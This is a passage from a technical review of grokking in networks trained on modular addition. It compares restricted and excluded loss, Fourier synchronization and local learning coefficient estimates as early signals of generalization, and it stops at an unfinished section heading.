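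Nanda and colleagues suggest a way to compute excluded loss without a list of the key frequencies. At each checkpoint, an experimenter removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn, computes the excluded loss for each, and takes the highest value. They say the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals, but they do not show the new curves. An experimenter could compute this version during training, but it still assumes that the network will use sine and cosine waves to add.

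It may also be less sensitive, because the network can still determine the answer from the other frequencies when one is removed. When Balcells removed the contribution of one frequency's neurons at a time from the finished network, the loss never rose above 0.025. That is about 100,000 times the intact network's loss, but far below the 5.27 that Nanda and colleagues got by removing all five frequencies' output directions.

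*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies restricted and excluded loss to a task whose correct rule, a fixed checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid of inputs, is known in advance. The part of the output that follows this rule has the same form at every checkpoint, so it can be identified without waiting for the finished network. In modular addition, the rule also fixes the right answers in advance, but not which frequencies a network will use to produce them.

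### Evidence from outside the curves

The strongest support for the two losses is the evidence that the finished network adds with the five key waves, because that evidence doesn't depend on how the loss curves looked during training. It shows that the losses track parts of the output that matter, but not when those parts first mattered. A researcher could therefore accept the whole account of the final algorithm and still dispute the boundary at step 1,400.

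The same three phases fit the other four networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with the same settings but different seeds, because their loss and Gini curves had much the same shapes. In a two-layer transformer, excluded loss also rose fairly smoothly before generalization, although sudden spikes in the loss made that run harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues plotted excluded loss for only one two-layer seed, so this example doesn't show how often the rise comes before generalization.

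They also trained networks without weight decay. In the typical run they plotted, the network memorized its training pairs and never generalized, and excluded loss did not rise. A good detector should behave this way, but one run isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The Gini coefficient was less reliable across training setups. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, some networks generalized, with test accuracy of about 99.6% or higher. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the other transformers that generalized, which covered a range of settings. A detector that required the embedding to be concentrated in a few frequencies would have missed them. The cosine formula also fit less well, explaining 71–74% of the variance in the logits for the lightest dropout.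 Restricted loss assumes that a few frequencies account for nearly all of the network's performance, so it would need checking again before anyone used it on such networks.

### Public checkpoints

Readers can repeat much of this analysis without training anything by using *grokking_full_run_data*, a 456 MB file that callummcdougall posted and Balcells used. It appears to hold the original run, because Balcells recovered the same five key frequencies from it, with the same 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14. Balcells's notebook includes code for both losses.

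There are also newly trained networks. 575-lab has published two runs, and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* reproduces the original setup with a different seed. All of these sets have a checkpoint every 100 steps.

| Checkpoint set | Modulus and training share | Checkpoints | Main frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| callummcdougall | 113, 30% | at least 400 | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| 575-lab, first run | 113, 30% | 400 | 21, 26, 34, 44 |
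| 575-lab, second run | 53, 50% | 200 | 2, 9, 20, 25 |
| *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer* | 113, 30% | 250 | 9, 33, 36, 38, 55 |

According to its description, the last of these runs finishes memorization at about step 1,500, close to the original 1,400, but circuit formation ends at about step 13,300 instead of 9,400, and cleanup ends at about 16,600. Using the original dates for this run would place the start of cleanup almost 4,000 steps too early. The 575-lab run with modulus 53 reaches 90% test accuracy much sooner, at step 1,637, which leaves only about 16 checkpoints before the onset. The runs with modulus 113 are more suitable for timing a detector.

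Anyone who wants finer spacing can use the original training code, which is on the companion website, *grokking paper*. 575-lab reports that its run with modulus 113 took about 21 minutes on a single data-centre graphics card and would take roughly three hours on an ordinary processor. According to a reader's notes on the analysis code, *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, the code builds each wave by multiplying two one-dimensional waves, then measures how strongly the network's activity follows it, instead of calling a standard two-dimensional Fourier routine. This detail is easy to miss when rewriting the code. Standard routines usually return complex numbers that combine sines and cosines, so their output must be converted to match the 20 waves in the definition of restricted loss.

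## The same losses in 29 runs aligned at their onset

In the original run, restricted and excluded loss both changed before test loss fell. A single run has one memorization time and one onset, so it can't show which of the two the losses follow. Mehendale and Chopra computed both losses in 29 transformers that memorized at almost the same time and generalized at very different times.

### Onsets from step 6,500 to step 21,000

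Their transformer closely follows the original, with one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and a weight decay of 1. The modulus is 97 instead of 113, so the 30% training share comes to 2,822 of 9,409 pairs. Each run lasted 25,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 250.

Mehendale and Chopra first trained 15 seeds, 14 of which reached 95% test accuracy, and used those runs to choose a method for dating the fall in effective rank. They then trained 15 more seeds to test the method, and all 15 generalized. The held-out seeds test only the rank measure, whereas the paper averages the two losses over all 29 runs that generalized.

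All 29 runs had fitted their training pairs by the first checkpoint, at step 250. The onset, at 95% test accuracy, came at step 11,914 on average, with a standard deviation of 4,116 steps.

A signal that followed memorization and appeared at step 4,500 in every run would come 2,000 steps before the earliest onset and 16,500 steps before the latest. A signal tied to the transition would appear at roughly the same distance from the onset in both runs.

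### When the two losses change

Mehendale and Chopra aligned the runs at their onsets and examined the 3,000 steps on either side. For each loss, they found the half-way point, which is the first checkpoint at which the loss had covered half the distance between its value at the start of this window and its final value. Restricted loss fell to its half-way point 1,966 ± 647 steps before the onset (mean and standard deviation), and excluded loss rose to its half-way point 1,026 ± 646 steps before the onset.

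The table gives averages over the 29 runs. Its last column is the number of directions that each of four weight matrices needs, a measure the next part explains.

| Steps from onset | Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 | 27–53 |
| −500 | 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 | 17–24 |
| 0 | 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 | 11–17 |
| +3,000 | 100% | 0.12 | 18.4 | 9–14 |

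Neither loss would have given much warning to someone already watching test accuracy. Accuracy averaged 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset, compared with about 1% for chance. By the time restricted loss had fallen halfway, the rise in accuracy had typically been visible for at least 1,000 steps. The lead of nearly 2,000 steps is measured against the point where accuracy reaches 95%, which comes after the rise has begun.

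The small scatter of the half-way points comes partly from the method. A half-way point can't lie outside the window, and a loss that drifted at a steady rate would be half-way at the onset in every run. Still, the late runs make it unlikely that the losses simply follow memorization. Eight of the 29 runs had not reached their onset by step 15,000, so their windows open after step 12,000. Losses tied to memorization would have settled long before that. The half-way points in those eight runs would fall almost anywhere in the window, which would probably make the standard deviation larger than the observed value of about 650 steps.

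The levels in the table need careful interpretation because Mehendale and Chopra filtered the 97 logits of each input separately and computed both losses on training pairs. A memorized answer is a single large logit, which contains a little of every wave, including the key ones. If a network had only memorized, and gave the right answer a logit of 20 and every other answer 0, its restricted loss under this filter would be about 2.7, well below the 4.6 from guessing uniformly among 97 answers. A restricted loss of 2.09 is therefore weak evidence of a general circuit. The later fall to 0.12 is much stronger evidence, since memorized logits would have to grow several times larger to produce it, and weight decay works against that.

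### Counting the directions that the outputs need

Linear algebra allows any weight matrix to be written as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece detects one direction in its input, writes one direction to its output, and has a strength called a singular value. Mehendale and Chopra kept only the k strongest pieces of one matrix, left the rest of the network alone, and compared the outputs on the test pairs with the original ones. Their count is the smallest k for which

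‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f is the list of all outputs of the intact network, f_k is the same list after the cut, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. In other words, the cut may change the outputs by at most 10%. For the transformer, they first subtracted each input's average logit, which has no effect on the probabilities.

Counting the pieces needed to preserve test accuracy would be more straightforward, but that count can fall even when the network has not become simpler. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so as the gap between the right answer and the runner-up grows, more pieces can be removed before any answer changes. This happened in the simple layered networks that Mehendale and Chopra also trained. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, the gap grew more than fourfold, and the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from about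 110 to 65 out of 128. But the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% was about 122 both shortly before the onset and at step 20,000.

In the transformers, the output count itself fell. For the weights into the neurons, the weights out of them and the final output layer, it had fallen half-way by an average of 740 to 960 steps before the onset, when test accuracy was around 60%. The half-way point came before the onset in 28 or 29 of the 29 runs, depending on the matrix. The embedding's count reached its half-way point later, an average of 26 steps after the onset, and kept falling afterwards. The embedding was also slow to settle in the original run.

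By the end of training, each of these matrices needed only 8 to 13 directions. The known algorithm accounts for about this many. Roughly four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's strength, and each frequency uses two directions, which gives about eight. In networks that never generalized, the number of directions also fell, but slowly, and it stayed two to nine times as high.

### What a rising excluded loss shows

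Nanda and colleagues interpreted the rise in excluded loss as circuit formation, followed by cleanup once excluded loss has levelled off. Mehendale and Chopra instead attribute the rise to the removal of memorizing components. They link circuit formation to the fall in restricted loss, about 900 steps earlier. They place the narrowing of the weight matrices in the cleanup phase because it coincides with the rise in excluded loss.

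The definition of excluded loss favours the second interpretation. Excluded loss leaves out the key waves, so it would not change if a general circuit grew next to an unchanged memorized solution and all the circuit's output was in the key waves. It rises only when the rest of the output gets worse at the training pairs.

Treating the rise as circuit formation assumes that the memorized part weakens because the general circuit is replacing it. This is plausible because training loss stays close to zero throughout. If so, excluded loss indirectly measures the circuit's growth, and cleanup removes the remaining memorization once fitting the training pairs no longer depends on it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the original analysis to other operations, similarly places the jump at the point where the general algorithm can compete with the memorized one.

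The removal interpretation assumes that everything outside the key waves is memorization, and the numbers in the table make this doubtful. If the memorized part shrank to nothing, the filtered outputs would be flat and excluded loss would stop at ln 97, about 4.6. The average was already 4.8 at 3,000 steps before the onset, and it climbed to 16.6. At that loss, the right answer gets a probability of about one in 16 million, so the remaining outputs must strongly favour wrong answers, which fading memorization can't explain on its own.

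One possible explanation is that the general circuit produces some output outside its five main frequencies, and this output favors wrong answers once the main waves are gone. In the run that Mehendale and Chopra examined for this, five frequencies carried 87.9% of the power in the logits, which leaves about 12% for everything else. If this explanation is right, growth of the general circuit can raise excluded loss directly, so the late part of the rise is not a clean measure of removal either.

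The two papers also date different parts of the curve. Nanda and colleagues dated the start of the rise in excluded loss to about 8,000 steps before test loss began to fall. The newer experiment's window starts 3,000 steps before the onset, when average excluded loss was already above the level of a blind guess. Most of the gradual shift they called circuit formation had probably happened by then.

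The results do conflict on one point. In the original account, test performance jumps after excluded loss has levelled off. In the 29 runs, average excluded loss was still climbing while average test accuracy rose from 16% to 58%, and the loss levelled off only when accuracy was around 80%. The two rises therefore overlap heavily, at least in these averages, though the difference in filters may contribute to the conflict.

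Settling the dispute would require measuring the two parts separately at every checkpoint:

- The strength of the general circuit is the size of the waves cos(w(a + b − c)) in the logits for unseen pairs, where memorization can't help.
- The strength of memorization is how much more the remaining logits favour the right answer on training pairs than on unseen ones.

If the general waves finish growing before the memorized advantage starts to shrink, formation and removal are separate stages, and the rise in excluded loss is part of removal. If the waves grow while the advantage shrinks, the rise reflects both, and the choice of name matters little. An experimenter could also copy a run just as excluded loss begins to rise and switch off weight decay in one copy. If the general waves kept growing in that copy while excluded loss stayed flat, excluded loss would be a poor measure of circuit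 formation.

### Fourier synchronization

Both losses require a list of key frequencies. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, proposed a measure that doesn't, based on how many neurons share a frequency. It takes four steps:

1. For each neuron, average its activity over all pairs with the same sum. With modulus 97, this gives 97 values.
2. Find the frequency of the strongest wave in those values.
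3. Find the frequency that the most neurons have in common, and the share s of neurons that have it.
4. Compute (s − c)/(1 − c), where c is one divided by the number of different frequencies.

The result is 0 if the neurons are spread evenly over the frequencies and 1 if they all share one frequency. The detector fires at the first checkpoint with a value of at least 0.80, which for modulus 97 means about 80% of the neurons share a frequency.

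Sivasankar trained nine two-layer transformers on addition with moduli from 53 to 131, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps. In all nine, the detector fired 500 to 3,000 steps before the 95% onset. The average lead was 1,722 steps, with a 95% interval from 1,111 to 2,333. The detector fires when the measure reaches the 0.80 threshold, though the paper describes this as the measure reaching its final level. In the run the paper follows most closely, the measure settled near 0.97 only at the onset.

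The measure doesn't carry over easily to the original transformer because that model's neurons are divided among five frequencies. If the groups were equal in size, the measure would be only about 0.19. Sivasankar also trained a one-layer transformer, in which synchronization came after the onset.

The lead also looks weaker when the runs are compared with one another. Five of the nine used modulus 97. The detector fired at steps 1,000 and 1,500 in the two with their onset at step 4,000, and at steps 1,000, 2,500 and 2,500 in the three with their onset at step 3,000, so a later onset did not go with a later alarm. Across these five runs, the lead has a standard deviation of about 1,150 steps, twice the onset's 550, so knowing when the detector fired would not have helped to predict the onset. Five runs with coarse checkpoints can't settle whether the alarm tracks the onset, but they show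 none of the tracking seen in the 29 transformers.

Sivasankar later reached much the same conclusion with more data. The revised paper, retitled *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, covers nine tasks, three of them multiplication modulo a prime and six built on small groups. Within a task, the times of synchronization and generalization were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.18 over 178 runs. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between the two varied more from seed to seed than the onset did. Sivasankar considers a lead over generalization weak evidence, because memorization also came before generalization in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin. The revision also reports that in one modular-addition run, removing the layer that the measure uses lowered accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component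 lowered it by at least 88.

The first version also reported that synchronization came earlier than a version of restricted loss in all nine addition runs. This version kept the seven most common frequencies in the second layer's neurons, and its detector fired when the loss fell below 0.5. The detector fired at the onset in eight runs and 1,500 steps after it in the ninth, whereas restricted loss in the 29 transformers had fallen half-way almost 2,000 steps before the onset. Part of the difference comes from the firing rule. Average restricted loss in the 29 runs was still 0.64 when test accuracy had reached 58%, so a threshold of 0.5 would have fired well after the half-way point. The order in which two arbitrary thresholds are crossed is weak evidence of which quantity changes first.

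One experiment in the first version is relevant to the dispute over removal. Sivasankar took a modulus-97 run at step 1,000, when synchronization was 0.84 and test accuracy was 10.6%, and continued it with different strengths of weight decay. With weight decays of 1, 2 and 3, the onset came 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps later, so the delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay. Strengths of 4 and 5 did not shorten the delay further and later made training unstable, and at 10 the network never generalized. Sivasankar concludes that the circuit was already complete at step 1,000 and that training only had to remove memorization after that.

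Another measurement in the same paper counts against that conclusion. With a weight decay of 1, a typical neuron responded to several frequencies early in training and did not settle on one until step 2,500. With a weight decay of 3, the network generalized at step 2,000. Either stronger decay also sped up the formation of the circuit, or the network can generalize before its neurons settle. In both cases, the shorter delay doesn't show that only removal remained.

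## The local learning coefficient: the first test on modular addition

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the complexity of a solution by how much room the weights have to move before the loss gets worse. Restricted loss, excluded loss and Fourier synchronization all assume that the network adds with waves, but an experimenter can compute the LLC from the weights and the training loss alone. In principle, it would therefore also work on a network whose mechanism nobody understands.

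The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same outputs. Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to single solutions in *The Local Learning Coefficient* and proposed a way to estimate it in large networks.

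### The volume around a solution

Suppose the weights w* are a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. With a low λ, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights are almost as good as w*.

With a single weight, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it stays within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

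| Tolerance ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 10,000, the interval for w² becomes 100 times shorter and the interval for w⁴ only 10 times shorter. For a loss of 100w², the interval at any given tolerance is a tenth as long as for w², but it shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so λ is still 1/2. The LLC, unlike the Hessian trace, therefore doesn't measure curvature.

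When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, their contributions to λ add up. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example with three weights. If all three have quadratic terms, λ is 3/2. Making two of the terms quartic lowers λ to 1. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. If all d weights of a model have quadratic terms, λ is d/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of weights.

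In a neural network, weights in different layers multiply each other, so adding up their separate contributions no longer gives the exponent. For example, a loss of (w₁w₂)² is zero whenever either weight is zero. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2, so the two weights together contribute only as much as one weight would alone. The factor in parentheses contains the kind of logarithm that the short formula leaves out.

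### Two solutions with the same loss

Bayesian learning spreads belief over all possible weights instead of choosing one setting. Each setting starts with some prior belief, which is then multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the training answers. For n examples with average loss L(w), this probability is exp(−nL(w)). The free energy F of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the total belief it ends up with, so regions with lower free energy hold more belief. Around a solution w*,

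F ≈ n L(w*) + λ ln n

plus smaller terms. The second term comes from the volume formula. Extra loss of less than about 1/n per example hardly changes the probability of the whole training set, so the region counts roughly in proportion to its volume at tolerance 1/n. That volume is c n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n plus a constant.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has the higher posterior probability. With 1,000 examples and an LLC lower by 2, the odds in its favor are about 1,000², or a million to one, ignoring constants. A simpler solution, meaning one with a lower LLC, can be more probable even if its loss is higher. With 1,000 examples, an LLC lower by 100 can offset an average loss up to 0.69 higher, because 100 × ln 1,000 is about 691, or 0.69 per example.

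This suggests why a network might eventually switch from a memorized table to a general method of addition, but not when. Gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights and doesn't compare volumes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the training set is fixed and only the training time increases. The paper therefore separates the question of which solution the theory favours from the question of when training reaches it.

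The theory starts from the average loss over all possible examples. A network that has only memorized its training pairs is far from a minimum of that loss because it gets unseen pairs wrong. Researchers therefore have to use the loss on the training set to compare memorization with generalization as two good solutions.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample weights near w* and record how much the loss rises. They sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added random noise.

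1. Start at w* and record the training loss there.
2. Take many small steps. Each step changes the weights w by

   −(h/2) [nβ ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise

   where h is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, usually computed on a random batch of examples. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*. The noise is a random number for each weight, with variance h.
3. Discard the early steps, when the weights are still moving away from w*, and average the loss over the rest.
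4. Compute the estimate:

   λ̂ = nβ (average loss − loss at w*)

The number β is an inverse temperature, and lower values let the weights move further. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/ln n, following a theorem by Watanabe.

The one-weight examples show why this works. With small steps and a weak pull, the sampler visits each w with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβL(w)). For a loss of w², the average of nβw² is therefore 1/2 at any temperature. For a loss of w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is 1/4. For 100w², the average of nβL(w) is again 1/2, because the steeper loss keeps the sampler closer to the minimum.

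The other settings can each distort the estimate. The table gives the advice of Lau and colleagues.

| Setting | Advice | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size h | tune with a standard check for numerical error | the estimate is too low | the estimate is too high or the sampling breaks down |
| Pull γ | 1 to 10 | the weights can escape to a lower loss, even making the estimate negative | the pull drowns out the shape of the loss |
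| Number of steps | continue until the loss stops rising | the estimate is too low | no harm except computing time |

Even a moderate pull makes the estimate undercount shallow directions. With nβ = 160 and γ = 5, the estimate is 0.49 for a loss of w² but only 0.20 for a loss of 0.01w², although the true value is 0.5 for both.

The choice of temperature is less settled. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often use values of β other than 1/ln n because the sampler works better with them. In a real network, the loss can have a different shape near the minimum than further out, so estimates at different temperatures may differ.

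Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation function, because mathematicians have worked out their exact coefficients. The estimates matched these exact values for networks of up to 100 million weights. There were no exact values for deep nonlinear networks, so Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, did not claim that the estimates were accurate for them.

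### Finished networks: addition against a random operation

In October 2023, at a hackathon in Melbourne, Panickssery and Vaintrob tried the estimator on one-layer networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons trained on modular addition. The task was useful because they could work out roughly what coefficient an ideal network should have. They trained five networks for each prime modulus and averaged the estimates.

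Panickssery and Vaintrob found that in networks that generalized, the estimate grew almost exactly in proportion to the prime p. Their theoretical minimum for a network with one circuit, meaning one frequency, was an effective dimension of 4p. A simple count gives the same number, because such a network needs a cosine and a sine for each of the p numbers at the input, and again at the output. They describe the gap between this minimum and their estimates, which were close to 8p, as less than a factor of two, though a slope of 8p is very nearly double. They suggest that the solutions they found always use at least two circuits, since every network had learned at least four.

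For comparison, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks of the same design on a random operation, a table of arbitrary answers in which swapping a and b doesn't change the answer. No rule exists for such a table, so a network has to memorize it. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly with the square of p. Up to p = 25, it matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. Above that, the fit got worse, which they attribute to the networks being too small to memorize the larger tables well.

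The difference in growth makes sense because a general method has to store something for each number, while memorization has to do so for each pair. If both patterns continued to modulus 113 with 30% of the table for training, the local learning coefficient would be about 3,830 for memorization and about 900 for the general method. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest prime in the experiment was 53.

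The exact match with 0.8p² may be partly coincidence. Swapping a and b doesn't change the answer, so every table entry where a and b differ has a duplicate. If the training set was a random 80% of the full table, it contained only about 0.48p² separate facts.

The number of circuits had little effect on the LLC estimate. At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circuits, yet their estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob argue that counting flat and curved directions from the Hessian (the table of the loss's second derivatives) would instead give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits. They expect the LLC to stay nearly the same across different numbers of circuits only within a certain range of regularization strengths. Within that range, a detector based on the LLC would be poor at showing when individual frequencies arrive,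 such as the four that became clean at different steps in the 575-lab run.

Their estimates also rose only slightly with network size, even though the largest networks had more than three times as many weights as the smallest. This may depend on the type of network, because Cullen and colleagues later found that the final LLC grew in proportion to width in networks with squared activations.

These results are good evidence that the estimator can distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has memorized a table. They are weaker evidence about grokking, which happens within a single network on a single task, because a network that has memorized part of an addition table may not have the same LLC as one that has memorized random answers. The factor of about two also makes the value of a single estimate less trustworthy than a comparison between networks measured with the same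 settings.

### Why a checkpoint has no exact value

A detector needs estimates from the middle of training, but the definition usually fails there because the weights are not at a minimum. If the loss slopes downhill in some direction, about half of the weights in a small ball around the checkpoint have a lower loss than the checkpoint. These weights stay within the tolerance however small it gets, so the volume doesn't shrink to zero and the exponent λ is zero for almost any slope.

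The sampling formula still produces a number, but that number depends on the settings, and no choice of settings gives a more correct one. Suppose the loss falls steadily by 0.01 per unit of one weight. With nβ = 160 and γ = 5, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, and this direction adds −(160 × 0.01)²/5, or about −0.5, to the estimate, enough to cancel the contribution of an ordinary quadratic direction. Doubling γ halves the effect, and a slope ten times steeper makes it a hundred times larger.

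Even a finished network may not be at a minimum of the training loss. Larger logits would still lower the loss, but weight decay keeps the weights from growing, so the loss still has a slope where training settles. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on large weights but left the penalty out of the loss used for sampling, so that loss would have such a slope. This fits with Panickssery and Vaintrob's finding that estimates for their finished networks were cleaner when the loss had come very close to zero.

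For checkpoints during training, Panickssery and Vaintrob changed the temperature and restricted the directions in which the sampler could move. They computed the gradient g once, at the checkpoint, and removed the part of every sampling step that pointed along it:

allowed step = step − (step · g / |g|²) g

The sampler can then move only in directions where the loss has zero slope at the checkpoint, which keeps it from immediately moving to a solution with lower loss. This restricts the sampler very little, because it removes only one direction out of thousands.

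The restriction removes the slope but doesn't turn the checkpoint into a minimum. The loss can be level in a direction and still curve downwards, like −v² at v = 0. A sampler that moves in that direction reaches lower losses, which lowers the estimate. No theorem connects the restricted estimate to the LLC of any solution. Panickssery and Vaintrob call it an ad hoc extension and say it is much more sensitive to settings than estimates at a minimum, although with fixed settings the curves looked similar from run to run.

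Hoogland and colleagues had similar success with a different remedy. In their transformers, a strong enough pull towards the checkpoint gave stable estimates throughout training. They consider it an open problem why this works, and suggest that the estimator may be measuring a different landscape, in which the checkpoint is a stationary point.

### Did the curve notice generalization?

Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that their estimates of the local learning coefficient closely followed the test loss during training, even though they used only training data to compute them. They think the curve shows the change from memorization to generalization, at the point where training loss levels off and test loss falls.

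A commenter could not find that moment in the plot. Test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply. The learning coefficient began to climb more steeply within the first ten, but the commenter thought falling training loss could explain this.

The commenter's explanation is plausible because the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint from the average loss nearby and multiplies the difference by nβ. With nβ = 160, if the loss at the checkpoint falls by 0.5 while the average nearby stays the same, the estimate rises by 80. A network that only memorizes would also lower its training loss, so the estimate could rise in the same way without any generalization.

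The direction of the change also supports the commenter's view. Results from the finished networks suggest that moving from memorization to a general method should lower the LLC, at least for larger primes, but here the LLC rises just as test loss starts to fall. The network may still have been fitting its training examples, or it may have been adding the general method before removing the memorized one. The plot doesn't show which.

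The objection is weaker when the estimate falls after training loss has levelled off near zero. The subtracted term then hardly changes, so a lower estimate must come from lower losses at the surrounding weights. That would be a real change in the loss landscape if the sampling settings suit both checkpoints.

The experiment doesn't establish the LLC as a transition detector. Panickssery and Vaintrob gave no rule for deciding when the LLC curve signals a transition, so we can't measure how early or late it does so. The curve's similarity in shape to the test loss is weak evidence, because both change a lot early in training. Their networks also generalized early, which left little time between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss.

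Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained many more networks with the same architecture. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table for modulus 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these once before grokking and once after, with a step size of 0.003, a pull of 5 and 500 sampling steps. Lakkapragada was testing whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok, by analogy with the speed of chemical reactions. Lakkapragada considers the result consistent with that hypothesis, but a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time to grok explained little of the variation.

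The free energy predicted the transition's timing poorly, even with an estimate from after the transition. We also can't calculate a false-alarm rate from this experiment, because Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only in runs that grokked. Estimating it in the other 332 runs would have shown whether a similar change also occurs without generalization.

Furman and Lau used a technique on deep linear networks that would help to test the commenter's explanation. At each checkpoint, they replaced the correct answers with the network's own outputs before sampling. This makes the checkpoint an exact minimum, which removes the slope and any direct effect of falling training loss. The result is the complexity of whatever the network currently computes, whether or not it is correct. If the curve for modular addition still changed at the onset after this replacement, falling training loss could not be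 the whole explanation.

A longer delay would help too, because training loss would have settled well before the network generalized. Cullen and colleagues later recorded LLC curves over 100 seeds in networks with such a delay.

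## LLC curves in networks with squared activations

The hackathon networks generalized so early that falling training loss could explain their LLC curves. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with a much longer delay before generalizing, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the LLC throughout training. They also derived formulas for the LLC of a memorizing solution and of a generalizing one, which give values to compare with the measured curve.

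### The networks and the sampler

The network has one hidden layer of K neurons. Its input is a list of 2p numbers, with ones in the positions for a and b and zeros elsewhere. Each neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b and squares the result. The output for each candidate answer is a weighted sum of these squares. Gromov gave an exact solution for networks of this kind. In the main experiment, p is 53 and K is 1,024, which gives 162,816 weights.

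Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the table, or about 1,124 of its 2,809 pairs, in batches of 128. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs and a target list with a one at the right answer and zeros elsewhere. They first center both by subtracting their averages over the examples, so the network can't lower the loss by learning a constant. Training lasted 100,000 epochs, with a checkpoint every 100.

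Each LLC estimate used three separate SGLD chains with nβ = 30, a localization strength of γ = 5 and a step size of 0.0001. Each chain discarded its first 100 steps and averaged the loss over the next 600.

### The shape of the curve

Training loss drops sharply early and training accuracy saturates almost at once, while validation accuracy (accuracy on the pairs left out of training) stays low for a long time. During this delay, the LLC rises to a peak. It then falls as validation accuracy climbs, and keeps falling after both accuracies have saturated until it plateaus. Cullen and colleagues found similar curves when they varied the modulus, width, learning rate and weight decay.

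The fall in the LLC estimate is better evidence than the hackathon curve, because falling training loss raises the estimate instead of lowering it. This effect is also small once the network fits its examples, since with nβ = 30 a drop in loss from 0.01 to zero adds 0.3 to the estimate.

The later part of the fall, after accuracy has saturated, is harder to explain. Cullen and colleagues suggest that continued training, influenced by weight decay, simplifies the network without changing its answers. But with this experiment's learning rate of 0.0001 and decay of 0.00001, the common form of weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.1% over the whole run. The effect could be larger in an optimizer that rescales the decay together with the gradient.

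### The peak as an alarm

The peak is the natural choice for an alarm because it comes before validation accuracy rises, whereas the plateau comes long after. But a detector can confirm the peak only once the LLC estimate has fallen far enough below its highest value to rule out sampling noise, and that delay shortens the warning.

In a hypothetical run, the LLC peaks at epoch 20,000 and then falls by 2% of its peak height every 1,000 epochs. Because the estimates are noisy, the experimenter waits for a 10% fall before raising the alarm, which happens at epoch 25,000. If validation accuracy reaches 95% at epoch 24,000, the peak comes 4,000 epochs before the onset, but the alarm comes 1,000 epochs after it.

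Cullen and colleagues don't propose a firing rule or report leads for individual runs. Their main plot averages 100 seeds, so it is much smoother than the curve someone would see when monitoring a single run. The runs are not aligned at their onsets. If seeds generalize at different times, averaging blurs both the peak and the rise in accuracy, and the distance between them may not match the lead in any one run.

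Hoogland and colleagues similarly used the turning points of LLC curves as boundaries between stages in transformers trained on text and on a regression task. They, too, located these points after training. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

The false-alarm rate is also unknown, and results from a different task give some reason for concern. The forum post *When Does the Local Learning Coefficient Track Circuit Formation?* trained small networks to compress several features into two dimensions. In some runs, the effective rank of the weights jumped from about 1.81 to 2.00, and the LLC was higher at these jumps than at random points in the same run. But the LLC drifted about three times as much in a setting where no such jump occurs. A detector that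 fired on large changes in the LLC would have done worse than chance there.

### What the formulas give for this network

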